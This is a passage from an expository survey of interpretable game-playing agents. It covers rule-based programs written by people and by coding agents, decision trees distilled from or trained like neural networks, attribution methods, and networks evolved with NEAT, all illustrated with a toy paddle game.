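Programmers can also explain their reasons in comments and in the names they choose. These are evidence of what the programmer intended, but they don't affect the agent's moves. For example, a comment reading "follow the ball" above a line that compares e with p would look correct throughout training.

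### Where readability fails

Rules in a list affect one another. Suppose a programmer adds a trick shot to the reference agent:

1. If b − e is greater than 3, move down.
2. If b is greater than p, move up.
3. Otherwise, move down.

The second line has not changed, but it no longer guarantees that the paddle moves up when the ball is above it, because the new line overrides it in 154 of the 1,000 states. None of those 154 states occur in training. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a million ways, far more than a person can check one by one.

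*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how hand-maintained rule systems decay. A new rule fixes one case and breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. Shorter code isn't necessarily easier to maintain. In Weng's example, 80 lines that all affect one another may be harder to maintain than 500 lines in clean, well-tested modules.

Automatic tuning can make weights hard to interpret. Because e equals b throughout training, 3b − 2e − p gives the same score as b − p in every training state, so tuning on those states alone could produce either formula. A reader who finds the weight of −2 might invent a strategic reason for it. The size of a weight can also mislead. In the evaluation function with the middle term, raising w from 0.4 to 0.9 changes no move in the 90 combinations of b and p where the ball and paddle are at different heights. Raising it from 0.9 to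 1.1 reverses the move in 12 of them, because the agent stops chasing balls near the edges.

Search, as in Stockfish, makes a decision even harder to follow. If both players choose between two moves at each step, looking ten steps ahead produces about a million sequences. A person can replay the line of moves the program judged best and add up the terms for its final position, but the choice also depends on all the lines the program rejected.

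### Using attribution when the code is open

The source code lists every rule but does not show how often each one affects the agent's move. A researcher can measure this by counting how often each rule fires, or by deleting a rule and replaying the games. The trick-shot rule never fires in training, so deleting it would have no effect there, but over all 1,000 states it fires in 210 and changes the move in 154.

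Shapley values can look very different from these counts. For the agent with the trick shot in the state b = 8, p = 3, e = 8, they are about 0.20 for b, 0.24 for p and 0.27 for e, with "up" coded as 1, "down" coded as 0 and missing heights filled in independently. The opponent's paddle gets the most credit for a move that the second rule made, because the first rule would have sent the agent's paddle down if e had been below 5. The values correctly describe how the whole program responds to its inputs, but they would poorly describe what decides its training games.

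Analysts can also use open code to test the attribution method. No line of the reference agent reads e, so e must get an attribution of exactly zero when missing features are filled in independently. If a software package gives any other value, either its estimate or its way of filling in missing features is wrong. For a weighted sum of independent concepts, an analyst can calculate the correct Shapley value by hand by multiplying the concept's weight by the difference between its current value and its average. A method that passes these tests may still explain a network poorly, but failing them is a reason not to use it.

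### Policies written by coding agents

Large rule systems used to take too much human labour to maintain, but coding agents have reduced that work. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files, running programs and reading the results. Weng used one, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, to write game policies, and named the process heuristic learning. The coding agent writes a program, which plays the game without help from the language model. The coding agent then studies the scores, logs and replays, edits the program, checks that it still succeeds where it did before, and has it play again. This process changes the program and its supporting files but not the language model's weights.

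Weng's Breakout agent is an example of this loop. In this Atari game, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. An early program predicted where the ball would land and scored 387 out of a possible 864. In the replay, the paddle kept returning the ball, but the ball was repeating a path that hit no new bricks. The coding agent added a rule that shifts the paddle's target after a long spell without points, and the score rose to 507. It then found that the paddle was overshooting fast, low balls. A rule that aims only three steps ahead of such balls raised the score to 839. In the final version, the shift in the paddle's target fades as the ball approaches, and a small correction allows for a delay in the paddle's movement. That version scored 864 in all three test games.

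*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) divides the work in the same way for games in which the program receives only screenshots as input. During play, the program runs on a 200-millisecond clock. Between plays, the language model inspects recorded frames and logs and can revise the program's image processing, timing or decision rule.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written programs with human ones. The study used twelve games from past years of a programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 archived programs by human entrants. Seven coding agents received the rules and one reference program for each game. Each could play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice, with replays, and could have its program ranked against the whole archive 16 times. The researchers ran every combination of agent and game three times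 and reported the median.

The strongest coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, came first in six games, and none of the seven agents came first in the other six. To measure rule complexity, the researchers rewrote each game's rules in a common formal notation and counted the elements. The counts ran from 1,127 for a maze game to 6,368 for a tower-defence game, with chess at 1,551. At least one coding agent came first in five of the six games with shorter rules, but in only one of the six with longer rules. Competition may explain part of this gap, since the games in which no coding agent came first had an average of 213 archived programs each, compared with 107 for the others.

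Detailed feedback improved the revisions. The coding agent GLM-5.3 finished first in the maze game when it received full replays of its test matches, but 11th when it was told only whether it had won each one. It also did worse without replays in the two other games tested. More practice helped less. When the researchers tripled its practice budget in four games where it had fallen short, it improved in two but came first in none.

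*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) compared policies written as code with language models that choose each move themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, wrote complete policies for 16 one-player games, including Minesweeper, Sudoku and 2048. A search procedure kept a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly chose one for the model to repair, taking 89 rounds on average. The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

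The programs' higher average overstates their strength against GPT-5.2. They won three games, lost five and tied eight, but had large margins in 2048, the fifteen puzzle and a peg-jumping puzzle. Both language models have since fallen well behind the best ones, so the programs' lasting advantage is probably cost. They cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this comparison because good play in them often requires search.

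*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which players must cooperate with partners they have never trained with. Each coding agent had two hours to write a policy and could test it only with copies of itself. The researchers then paired policies from separate runs. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a kitchen game in which one cook may not know the recipe, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points, compared with 23 for the best of the earlier learning methods in the main comparison. In all 30 comparisons, the revised final program scored higher with partners from other runs than the first program submitted for testing.

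Neural networks did better in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The networks scored up to 24.4 with partners from separate training runs, compared with 19.5 for Fable's programs. Chirra and colleagues suspect the programs scored lower because it is hard to write code that tracks what a long history of hints implies. When they gave Fable a written description of conventions that human players use, its programs scored 20.3 with a bot that follows those conventions, while the best of the standard networks scored 5.6 with the same bot. Hybrid networks, trained partly to imitate the programs, scored about 24 with each other and 22 with the bot. The hybrids are less transparent than the programs, because they are deep policies that nobody can read as a list of rules.

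### How readable are these programs?

Weng lists explainability among the advantages of heuristic learning, because people can often translate the policies into plain language. Yang and colleagues, Chirra and colleagues and Lou and colleagues did not test whether people could predict a program's moves from its source. The available evidence is about the programs' length, structure and comments. Chirra and colleagues give the fullest figures, averaged over eleven game settings. Their complexity measure is roughly the number of independent paths through a program, and it also counts each choice between two computed values.

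| Language model | Lines of code | Complexity | Average rank among seven models when separate runs play together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 133 | 51 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 298 | 96 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 182 | 135 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 316 | 160 | 1.7 |

The highest-ranked models wrote the most complex programs, though not always the longest. A person could read 182 lines of code in one sitting, but 135 decision points are too many to keep in mind at once.

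Readability can vary greatly within a single file, as in one complete program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Overcooked V2. The program has about 145 lines and few comments. It chooses the cook's action using an ordered list of rules, written as nested selections. A cook holding a finished dish normally delivers it. A cook with a plate goes to the pot, and a cook with an ingredient usually adds it to the pot. An empty-handed cook fetches a plate if the pot is full, fetches an ingredient if it knows what to cook, and otherwise waits for the recipe.

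The partner's code is much harder to follow. It uses nine remembered numbers, including an estimate of how quickly the cook adds ingredients, to decide when to press a button that displays the recipe. One line sets a time limit of 20 steps plus eleven thirds of that estimate, and no comment explains either number. A reader would need all nine values and the current screen to trace a single decision. Chirra and colleagues explain this excerpt and others, and disclose that they used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the programs.

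The excerpt that Lou and colleagues publish from the Minesweeper policy has far more comments. The policy opens near the centre, deduces which cells must be safe, and guesses only when deduction fails. Comments label each stage and most of the steps within it. According to one comment, the program assumes ten mines, so a reader can see that it would misjudge some risks on a board with a different number. Lou and colleagues do not report how long the programs are.

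Yang and colleagues used an automatic, approximate method to sort the code of 84 final programs by type. On average, if-then rules and hand-weighted scores made up 79% of the decision code, and path-finding and similar map searches made up 13%. Code that looks ahead through possible moves exceeded 10% in only seven programs, so this kind of search, which makes a move untraceable, was rare. The researchers do not report the programs' total lengths or how well they were commented, but line numbers in excerpts from one program reach 477, so at least one file had at least 477 lines.

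That program, written by GLM-5.3 for a game about mining gold and upgrading heroes, rose from 41st place to second. One of its weights is a penalty for sending a miner to an occupied mine, where a second miner adds nothing. The coding agent raised this penalty from 600 to 2,000 and then to 5,000, and the second increase took the program from 29th place to 18th. A reader can work out what the penalty is for, but would need the match records to find out why it was set to 5,000.

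A record of the revisions can supply some of these reasons. Chirra and colleagues required their coding agents to log the hypothesis behind each change, the test results, and why they kept or rejected it. Without such a record, even very simple code may explain little. One of Weng's runs, on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, produced a list of 86 short action routines that the program runs through with almost no input from the screen. The list is easy to read but contains no reason for any of the moves.

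### Chess strategies as logic programs

Another way to get readable programs is to restrict the vocabulary before learning starts. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (about 2023), Krishnan, Potts and colleagues learned chess strategies as rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule names a starting square and a destination, and lists the conditions under which it suggests the move. They illustrate this with a rule they wrote themselves for the fork, a standard tactic. A move is a fork if the moved piece then attacks two enemy pieces on different squares. Chess players already know these terms, so the rule meets Lipton's requirement that each part have an intuitive meaning. A player can also see that the rule does not check whether the opponent can capture the forking piece.

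The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for rules that cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. The positive examples were moves from the games being imitated, and the negative ones were other moves. Krishnan and colleagues trained the system on 1,297 positions and moves from beginners' online games and tested it on 100 more. They used Stockfish to measure how far each suggested move was from the one the beginner had played. By that measure, the learned rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, but random moves are a weak baseline.

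In a second experiment, a neural network wrote programs for a simple robot on a grid, using a small language of moves, turns, loops and tests such as "front is clear". The network matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks after trying 28 to 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried 295 to 30,278. Krishnan and colleagues left it to later work to study whether people understand the learned strategies or play better after reading them.

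## Agents built from decision trees

An ordinary decision tree can only compare one feature at a time with a fixed number, whereas a hand-written program can test any condition its author thinks of. A learning algorithm usually chooses the feature and the number for each test in the tree. Suppose a paddle-game tree first tests whether b is above 5 and, if it is, tests whether p is above 5. If p is not above 5, the tree reaches a leaf marked "up". The agent therefore moves up when b = 8 and p = 3, as it does in every other state that reaches that leaf.

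### How an algorithm grows a tree

The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), starts from a table of states labelled with actions. It tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the test that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, and repeats this within each group. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action.

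In the 100 training states of the paddle game, the reference agent moves up in 45 and down in 55, so the impurity is 1 − 0.45² − 0.55², or 0.495. The test "is b above 5?" splits the states into two groups of 50, one with 35 ups and the other with 10. Their average impurity is 0.37, and no other cut-off on b does better. However, "is p above 5?" and "is e above 5?" do equally well. The software has to break this three-way tie arbitrarily, so the first test in the tree may refer to the opponent's paddle even though the reference agent never reads it.

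CART also never changes a test after choosing it. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) argues that choosing each test for its immediate benefit often produces a worse tree than choosing all the tests together.

### Why the paddle rule takes 19 leaves

A tree that tests b and p separately needs at least 19 leaves to match the reference rule, because the states in each leaf must form a rectangle on the grid of b and p and all require the same action. Each test splits the range of a single height, so a leaf contains the states where b lies in one range and p in another.

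The rule is to move down in the ten states where b equals p. If one leaf held two of these states, such as b = p = 3 and b = p = 7, its rectangle would also include b = 7, p = 3, where the paddle must move up. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the ten states.

In nine states, the ball is one step above the paddle and the paddle must move up. No two of these states can share a leaf. For example, a leaf holding both b = 4, p = 3 and b = 8, p = 7 would also include b = 4, p = 7, where the paddle must move down. These states therefore need nine more leaves, for a total of at least 19. Tests on e cannot reduce this number, because the same argument applies to the 100 states that share any one value of e.

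A simple chain of tests reaches this minimum:

1. If p is above 9, move down.
2. Otherwise, if b is above 9, move up.
3. Otherwise, if p is above 8, move down.
4. Otherwise, if b is above 8, move up.

The chain continues this way to "is p above 1?" and "is b above 1?". The one remaining state, b = p = 1, gets "down". The full chain has 18 tests and 19 leaves.

On a court with n heights, the same proof gives 2n − 1 leaves, so a tree for 100 heights would need 199. A tree that receives b − p as a feature needs only two leaves on a court of any height. Comparing two agents by tree size therefore makes little sense unless both trees use the same features.

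### Copying a network

The labelled states often come from a neural network that already plays well. In the simplest form of distillation, behaviour cloning, a researcher records the game states the network meets and the actions it takes, then fits a tree to them. The record covers only the states the network visits. A good Pong network keeps its paddle close to the ball, so the record may have no examples of how to recover when the tree lets its paddle fall behind.

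DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fills this gap by letting the tree play. The network then labels every state the tree reached with the action the network would have taken there. The researcher adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats the process.

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although many cost nothing. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a variant, Q-DAgger, that gives each state s a weight:

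w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the network's estimate of its return from s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if it first takes action a and then plays normally. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the estimated return lost by taking the worst one. Suppose a Pong network's estimate is 3 more points. If the ball is about to arrive, the worst move might lower the estimate to 2, a weight of 1. If the ball has just left, there is time to recover, and the worst move might lower it only to 2.95, a weight of 0.05.

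VIPER, their method for extracting trees, uses the weights as follows:

1. Play a set of games, with the network choosing the moves in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds.
2. Label every state reached with the network's action and add it to the collection.
3. Draw a new sample from the whole collection, with each state's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.
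5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that performs best in testing.

In the Pong example, the third step draws the state with the arriving ball 20 times as often as the other state. The weight can be too high when there are more than two actions. For example, a state with one disastrous action and two equally good ones gets a high weight, even though confusing the two good ones would do no harm.

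Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which the policy with fewer mismatched moves is the worse one. It disagrees with the network in a tiny share of states but earns no reward because its few mistakes are decisive, while another policy disagrees far more often and earns almost the full reward. High fidelity, measured as the share of matching actions, therefore does not guarantee similar reward. Bastani and colleagues proved that Q-DAgger limits the loss of reward, but the proof does not cover decision trees, so VIPER has no such guarantee.

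In experiments from 2018, VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores in Atari Pong, a simplified Pong and a pole-balancing task. The inputs were quantities such as positions and speeds, not pixels. The researchers also proved that the agent never loses the simplified game, in which a wall replaces the opponent. Each leaf fixes the paddle's move and the ball travels in straight lines, so a solver could check whether any permitted starting position would let the ball escape within 40 steps. It found one at first, but none after the researchers made the paddle slightly longer. A computer can therefore prove that an agent plays safely even when its tree, with hundreds of nodes, is too large for people to read easily.

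Later results are less favourable to VIPER. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, report that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that DAgger and Q-DAgger performed about equally well on the original Atari Pong with the same number of nodes. Their trees used a different kind of test and a different size limit, either of which may explain why Q-DAgger's advantage disappeared.

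### Training the tree directly

A small tree that copies a network may use leaves to reproduce behaviour that earns no reward. It may also be unable to copy the network at all, and Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that such a tree plays badly. An alternative is to optimise the tree directly for reward.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, did this with SYMPOL, which trains a tree by gradients, as one would train a network. It starts with a full tree of fixed depth and writes the policy as a sum over leaves:

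π(s) = Σ aₗ × Lₗ(s)

Here aₗ is the action stored in leaf l, and Lₗ(s) is 1 if state s reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The answer to a test jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, so it has no useful gradient. SYMPOL computes a smooth S-shaped function of the gap between the feature and the cut-off, then rounds the result to 0 or 1. It leaves the rounding out when it calculates the gradient. It treats the choice of feature at each node in a similar way. The agent that plays is therefore an ordinary tree throughout training and needs no conversion at the end that could lose information. A neural network estimates the values of states during training but does not choose moves.

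Changing the test at the top of the tree can send a large share of all states down a different branch, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL counters this by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. After training, it removes branches that no state can reach. For example, if an earlier test has established that b is under 5, it removes the "yes" branch of a later test "is b above 7?".

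On a set of benchmark tasks, SYMPOL outperformed the other tree methods that Marton and colleagues tested, including trees distilled from networks. In most tasks it was comparable to a full neural network. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes, which Marton and colleagues contrast with 1,000 for VIPER. The contrast is somewhat unfair, since Bastani and colleagues wanted VIPER to produce trees that a computer could verify and had less reason to keep them small.

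If the rules of a game are fully known and it has at most a few thousand states, a solver can search for the best tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer's program, OMDT, states the entire problem as one large optimisation, which is slow to solve. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) report in *SPOT* that OMDT took hours to overtake VIPER at noughts and crosses.

SPOT, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, breaks the problem into rounds. It calculates the value of every state under the current tree and then looks for the tree that maximises

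Σ Φ(s) × Q(s, the tree's action in s)

where Φ(s) reflects how often the current tree visits s. To find that tree, SPOT divides the possible trees into groups and calculates an upper limit on the score within each group by letting every state use whichever tree in the group suits it best. It discards any group whose limit is below the best score found so far, and subdivides the rest.

Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches the best possible policy if a tree of the permitted size can represent it. Their experiments used shortcuts, including equal weights for all states and a limit of five minutes per round. Given an hour for each of nine tasks, SPOT beat OMDT on five with trees three tests deep and on seven with trees four tests deep. The researchers did not compare SPOT with distilled trees. Only two of the nine tasks were games: noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a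 tiger chasing an antelope. In a separate speed test, SPOT could not prove within about four hours that it had found the best tree for even one round on either game.

The tiger's tree shows how easily a reader can attribute behavior to a tree that its rules don't produce. The tiger and a randomly moving antelope share a five-by-five grid, and eight leaves cover all 625 states. In one part of the tree, the tiger moves up when its height is below the fixed number 0.4 and down when it is above. Xiong and colleagues describe this as pursuit, in which the tiger moves up when it is below its prey and down when it is above, but the test doesn't use the antelope's height. Followed literally, the two rules make the tiger move back and forth between the second and third rows for every antelope position that part of the tree covers. This isn't pursuit, though it may be a good way to catch an animal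 that wanders at random.

### Tests that compare two features

A tree could express pursuit if its tests compared the two animals' positions. Oblique trees can do this because they test combinations of features. INTERPRETER, which Kohler and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps CART but gives it the difference between every pair of features as well as the features themselves. In the paddle game, CART could then test b − p without a designer having to supply that difference. INTERPRETER then converts the tree into a short Python program.

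Differences add many features, so INTERPRETER first removes those that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. In the submarine game Seaquest, this cuts the number of features from 172 to 54. Its 64-node programs matched or beat the networks they copied in six of eight Atari games. In Tennis, no tree of that size could match the network.

Kohler and colleagues also found that trees testing one feature at a time performed far worse than the networks in the Atari games. VIPER did get a perfect score in Pong, but its trees could be many times larger. A 64-node tree has about 32 leaves, enough for an exact paddle rule on a court with only 16 heights. Real Pong has many more heights, although the paddle is several pixels long, so its position need not be exact.

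The programs are short enough to edit by hand. One of the six tests in a Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle. Replacing that height with the ball's left performance in the normal game unchanged and prevented the usual collapse in performance when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, the game gives the agent no points for bringing rescued divers to the surface, so the original program rarely did. After the researchers added one line that made the submarine go up once it had collected a diver, the share of games in which it saved at least one rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

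For Tennis, they extracted two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and added a test to choose between them. The pair outperformed a single 64-node program, so here, as with b − p, one well-chosen distinction helped more than extra leaves.

### Trees for board games

A decision tree for a board game such as chess would need thousands of labels if every possible move had its own. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, instead built trees that judge one candidate move at a time. Each test checks whether the move fits a local pattern, such as completing a line of five pieces. A program finds these patterns by playing against itself, starting from simple ones and combining them.

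The researchers tried several outputs. The most precise was a raw score, which means little until it is compared with the scores of other moves. A second type of tree sorts moves into the best quarter, the middle half and the worst quarter. A third estimates how likely a move is to be the best one. The easiest form to follow is a chain of rules, in which the first matching pattern determines the result.

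Across 43 games, the forms designed to be easier to read generally played worse, though the first three types often differed only slightly. Small trees also helped guide a search program. In tests on 30 games with one second per move, search guided by raw-score trees three tests deep won an average of 70% of matches against the same search without guidance. Search guided by the full set of patterns won 58%, probably because its several hundred patterns took too long to check. Each small tree used at most seven.

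Soemers and colleagues then read some of the smallest trees. For noughts and crosses, two single-test trees used different but sensible patterns. One blocks a line of two enemy marks, and the other in practice picks the centre square. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, one tree favoured moves that cut a possible link between two enemy pieces. Another strongly discouraged a pattern with no tactical meaning known to the researchers, who suspect it came from weak play during training. A third assigned at least 93% of its confidence to the middle half whether or not its pattern matched, so it gave a person almost no guidance. All of these trees are trivial to simulate, but some are of little use as advice.

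### Pruning a finished tree

A tree that is too large can also be cut down after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with neural networks, distils each into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, and then prunes the trees. The tasks involve controlling a simulated body or vehicle and have no opponent, so the results may not carry over to contests such as chess or Pong. Distillation alone changed the average reward considerably in some tasks:

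| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D (walking) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The study attributes the losses in HalfCheetah and Walker2D to the limit on the tree's number of leaves. For LunarLander, it suggests that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. In either case, the tree behaves quite differently from the network, so it would be a poor explanation of how the network plays.

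The most successful pruning method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least visited ones and replays the task. If the reward falls too far, the method restores them and tries removing half as many. The replay is needed because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. A simpler step merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which never changes the agent's behaviour.

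The last pruning step shown for CartPole cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. Pruning had a less consistent effect in a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, where the average reward fell from about 237 with 1,024 leaves to 149 with 117, then rose to 206 with 32. Part of this rise may be due to chance, because results varied widely between attempts. The study uses the number of leaves as a measure of interpretability but acknowledges that a larger tree with clearer features may be easier to read, as the paddle game also suggests.

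### What attribution adds to a tree

A tree lists every test, and TreeSHAP can calculate exact credits for the features. However, Izza and others found that the path to a leaf can contain tests that the decision does not need. In an extreme case from the 19-leaf chain, the computer works through all 18 tests in the state b = 1, p = 1 before it reaches "down". The last test shows that b is not above 1. That result alone guarantees the move, because a ball at height 1 can never be above the paddle. The other 17 tests, including all nine on p, are unnecessary for explaining this decision.

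Pruning cannot remove these tests, because other states need them and no smaller tree is correct. To explain one move briefly, a reader has to find the smallest set of test results on its path that still guarantees the action.

Exact Shapley values do not solve this problem. With "up" coded as 1, "down" as 0 and missing heights filled in independently, b gets −0.675 and p gets 0.225 in this state. p gets positive credit because the agent usually moves up when the paddle is low, but the paddle's height makes no difference here.

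### Where a distilled tree stops explaining the network

A surrogate tree can explain a network's choice only in states where the two pick the same action, and even there they may rely on different features. The 19-leaf tree contains nine tests on b. Because e equals b in every training state, a learning algorithm could replace any of them with the same test on e. That gives 2⁹, or 512, versions that match the reference agent perfectly in training. If only the top test of a balanced tree changes, to "is e above 5?", the tree is wrong in 150 of the 1,000 states. If all nine tests change, the tree becomes the rule that follows the opponent's paddle and is wrong in 330. The training games provide no evidence of which version matches the network's calculation. The test on the opponent's paddle in INTERPRETER's Pong program is therefore weak evidence about the network the program copied, although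 the test did determine how the program played.

*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) fitted decision trees to a deep agent in 13 Atari games, using the positions and speeds of objects as features. When tested on play not used to fit them, the trees predicted 97% of the agent's actions in Ms Pacman, 90% in Pong and 58% in Boxing. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, accuracy in Seaquest fell from 99% to 73%.

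To check whether the network relied on the same objects as the surrogate tree, they took the objects with the highest Shapley values in the surrogate and replaced their features with values from other states. They chose the replacement that most changed the surrogate's prediction. The network then changed its action in 72% of cases on average, with a range from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms Pacman. This suggests that the tree and the network often depend on the same objects. They did not report how often the network changed its action after similar swaps of low-ranked objects, so it is hard to tell how much of the 72% reflects a general sensitivity to unusual screens.

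Logical rules can serve as surrogates too. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded trained networks at play and translated each state into statements such as "a requested shelf is one cell to the north". A program then searched for the shortest set of rules that reproduced the recorded actions. In a warehouse task where two robots fetch shelves, one rule moves a robot forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

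Rules like this are easy to read but cover only part of what the robots do. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules recommended the action a robot took. The share rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules for picking up and putting down shelves scored much higher than those for moving, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place by many different routes. The measure is generous because it ignores cases where a rule recommended an action the robot did not take, so a set of rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100%.

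## Agents found by evolution

Evolution can produce a policy in almost any form, including a neural network, a decision tree or a short program. It needs only a way to make random changes and a score for each result, called its fitness, such as the points an agent wins over ten games. Fitness normally doesn't measure how readable the policy is, which depends on what the researcher allows to evolve and how large the policy grows.

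### How NEAT builds a network

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), the best-known method for evolving a network's wiring along with its weights. NEAT starts with the least wiring possible. In the paddle game, every network in the first generation would link b, p, e and a constant input directly to the output, with four random weights and no hidden nodes (units between the inputs and the output).

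Each link is a gene that records where the link starts and ends, its weight, and whether it is switched on. Mutation can change the weights, add a link between two unconnected nodes, or add a node in the middle of an existing link. Adding a node switches off the old link and replaces it with two new ones. The link into the new node gets a weight of 1 and the link out of it gets the old link's weight, so the network's output changes only slightly at first.

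NEAT also combines pairs of parents, which is difficult when their wiring differs. If one parent lists its hidden nodes as A, B, C and the other lists the same nodes as C, B, A, a child can inherit C, B, C and no A. NEAT avoids this by giving each new gene a serial number that all its descendants inherit. Genes with the same number match. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random and the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

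A new node often lowers the score until its weights have had time to adjust. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, which compete mainly among themselves. The distance between two networks is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here E is the number of genes newer than any in the other network, D is the number of other unmatched genes, and W is the average weight difference between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger network, but can be set to 1 when both have fewer than 20. In most experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and c₃ to 0.4, and treated networks more than 3 apart as separate species. For example, if the matching weights of two paddle players differ by 0.5 on average, N is 1, and one player has an extra node, which adds two new genes, the distance is 2.2 and the players can be in the same species. A second extra node raises the distance to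 4.2, which puts them in separate species.

NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. A species' share of the next generation therefore depends on its average raw fitness, not its size. This gives a small species with a new structure time to improve.

Stanley and Miikkulainen checked that each part of NEAT was necessary by removing the parts one at a time and testing the result on balancing two poles on a moving cart. Full NEAT tested 3,600 networks on average before it found a solution. It needed 5,557 without crossover and 23,033 with random starting networks. When every network had a fixed layer of ten hidden nodes, 80% of the runs failed. Full NEAT's solutions had between zero and four hidden nodes.

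NEAT starts with small networks to speed up the search, and readable networks are a by-product. It does not guarantee the smallest network. One test, which required the network to output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, can be solved with a single hidden node. NEAT solved it in all 100 runs but found the one-node solution in only 22 of them, and its solutions averaged 2.35 hidden nodes.

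### Small and large evolved networks

One of the pole-balancing networks was small enough for Stanley and Miikkulainen to explain completely. It solves a harder version of the task, in which the network receives the angles of the poles but not their speeds. Its single hidden node has a link back to itself, which carries information over from the previous step, so the node can detect whether the poles are falling towards or away from each other. A reader needs some physics to see this, and cannot work out the output from the current state alone, because it also depends on the information carried over.

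Many researchers instead fix the wiring in advance and evolve only the weights. A fully connected paddle player with ten hidden nodes has 51 weights, including those on the constant input. Its hidden nodes could be arranged in 3.6 million orders without changing any move, so comparing two such networks weight by weight would be meaningless.

In 2017, Salimans and others showed that evolution could train the weights of the far larger deep networks used for Atari games. *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks* (Custode and Iacca, 2022) lists that work among the non-interpretable systems with a perfect score in Pong, alongside systems trained by gradients. A reader has the same problem interpreting the finished weights in both cases.

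NEAT can produce unreadable networks too. *NeuroPAL* (2025) applies it to the strategy game StarCraft, using 32-by-32 sections of the map as input. Linking every square of a section directly to one output would take 1,024 weights before evolution added anything. Some methods keep the genes compact by evolving rules for building a network instead of listing every link. A short set of genes can then produce a very large network, which a person would still have to read to follow a move. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), standard neuroevolution competes well with gradient methods when networks are small but tends to scale poorly to very large ones, and NEAT does best on small to moderate sizes.

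### Reading an evolved paddle player

Suppose evolution produces a paddle player that moves up when

0.9b − p + 0.65 > 0

and down otherwise. It has no link from e, which is possible in versions of NEAT that can delete links. When b = 8 and p = 3, the sum is 4.85, so the paddle moves up.

The network agrees with the reference rule in 94 of the 100 combinations of b and p. The six exceptions all occur when the paddle is level with the ball (b = p). The sum is then 0.65 − 0.1b, which is positive up to height 6, so the network moves the paddle up at heights 1 to 6, where the reference agent moves it down. At heights 7 to 10 both agents move it down. The network therefore moves a level paddle towards the middle of the court at every height except 6, much like a rule that a designer might add by hand. The weights do not show whether evolution kept this behaviour because it won points or because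 it did no harm. Replaying the games with the reference rule instead would help to settle that.

A reader can also use the formula to predict a failure on a taller court. The sum equals (b − p) + 0.65 − 0.1b, so with the ball at b = 17 and the paddle at p = 16, it is −0.05 and the paddle moves away from the ball. This never happens on the original court, because 0.1b is at most 1 there and the sum stays positive whenever the ball is at least one step above the paddle.

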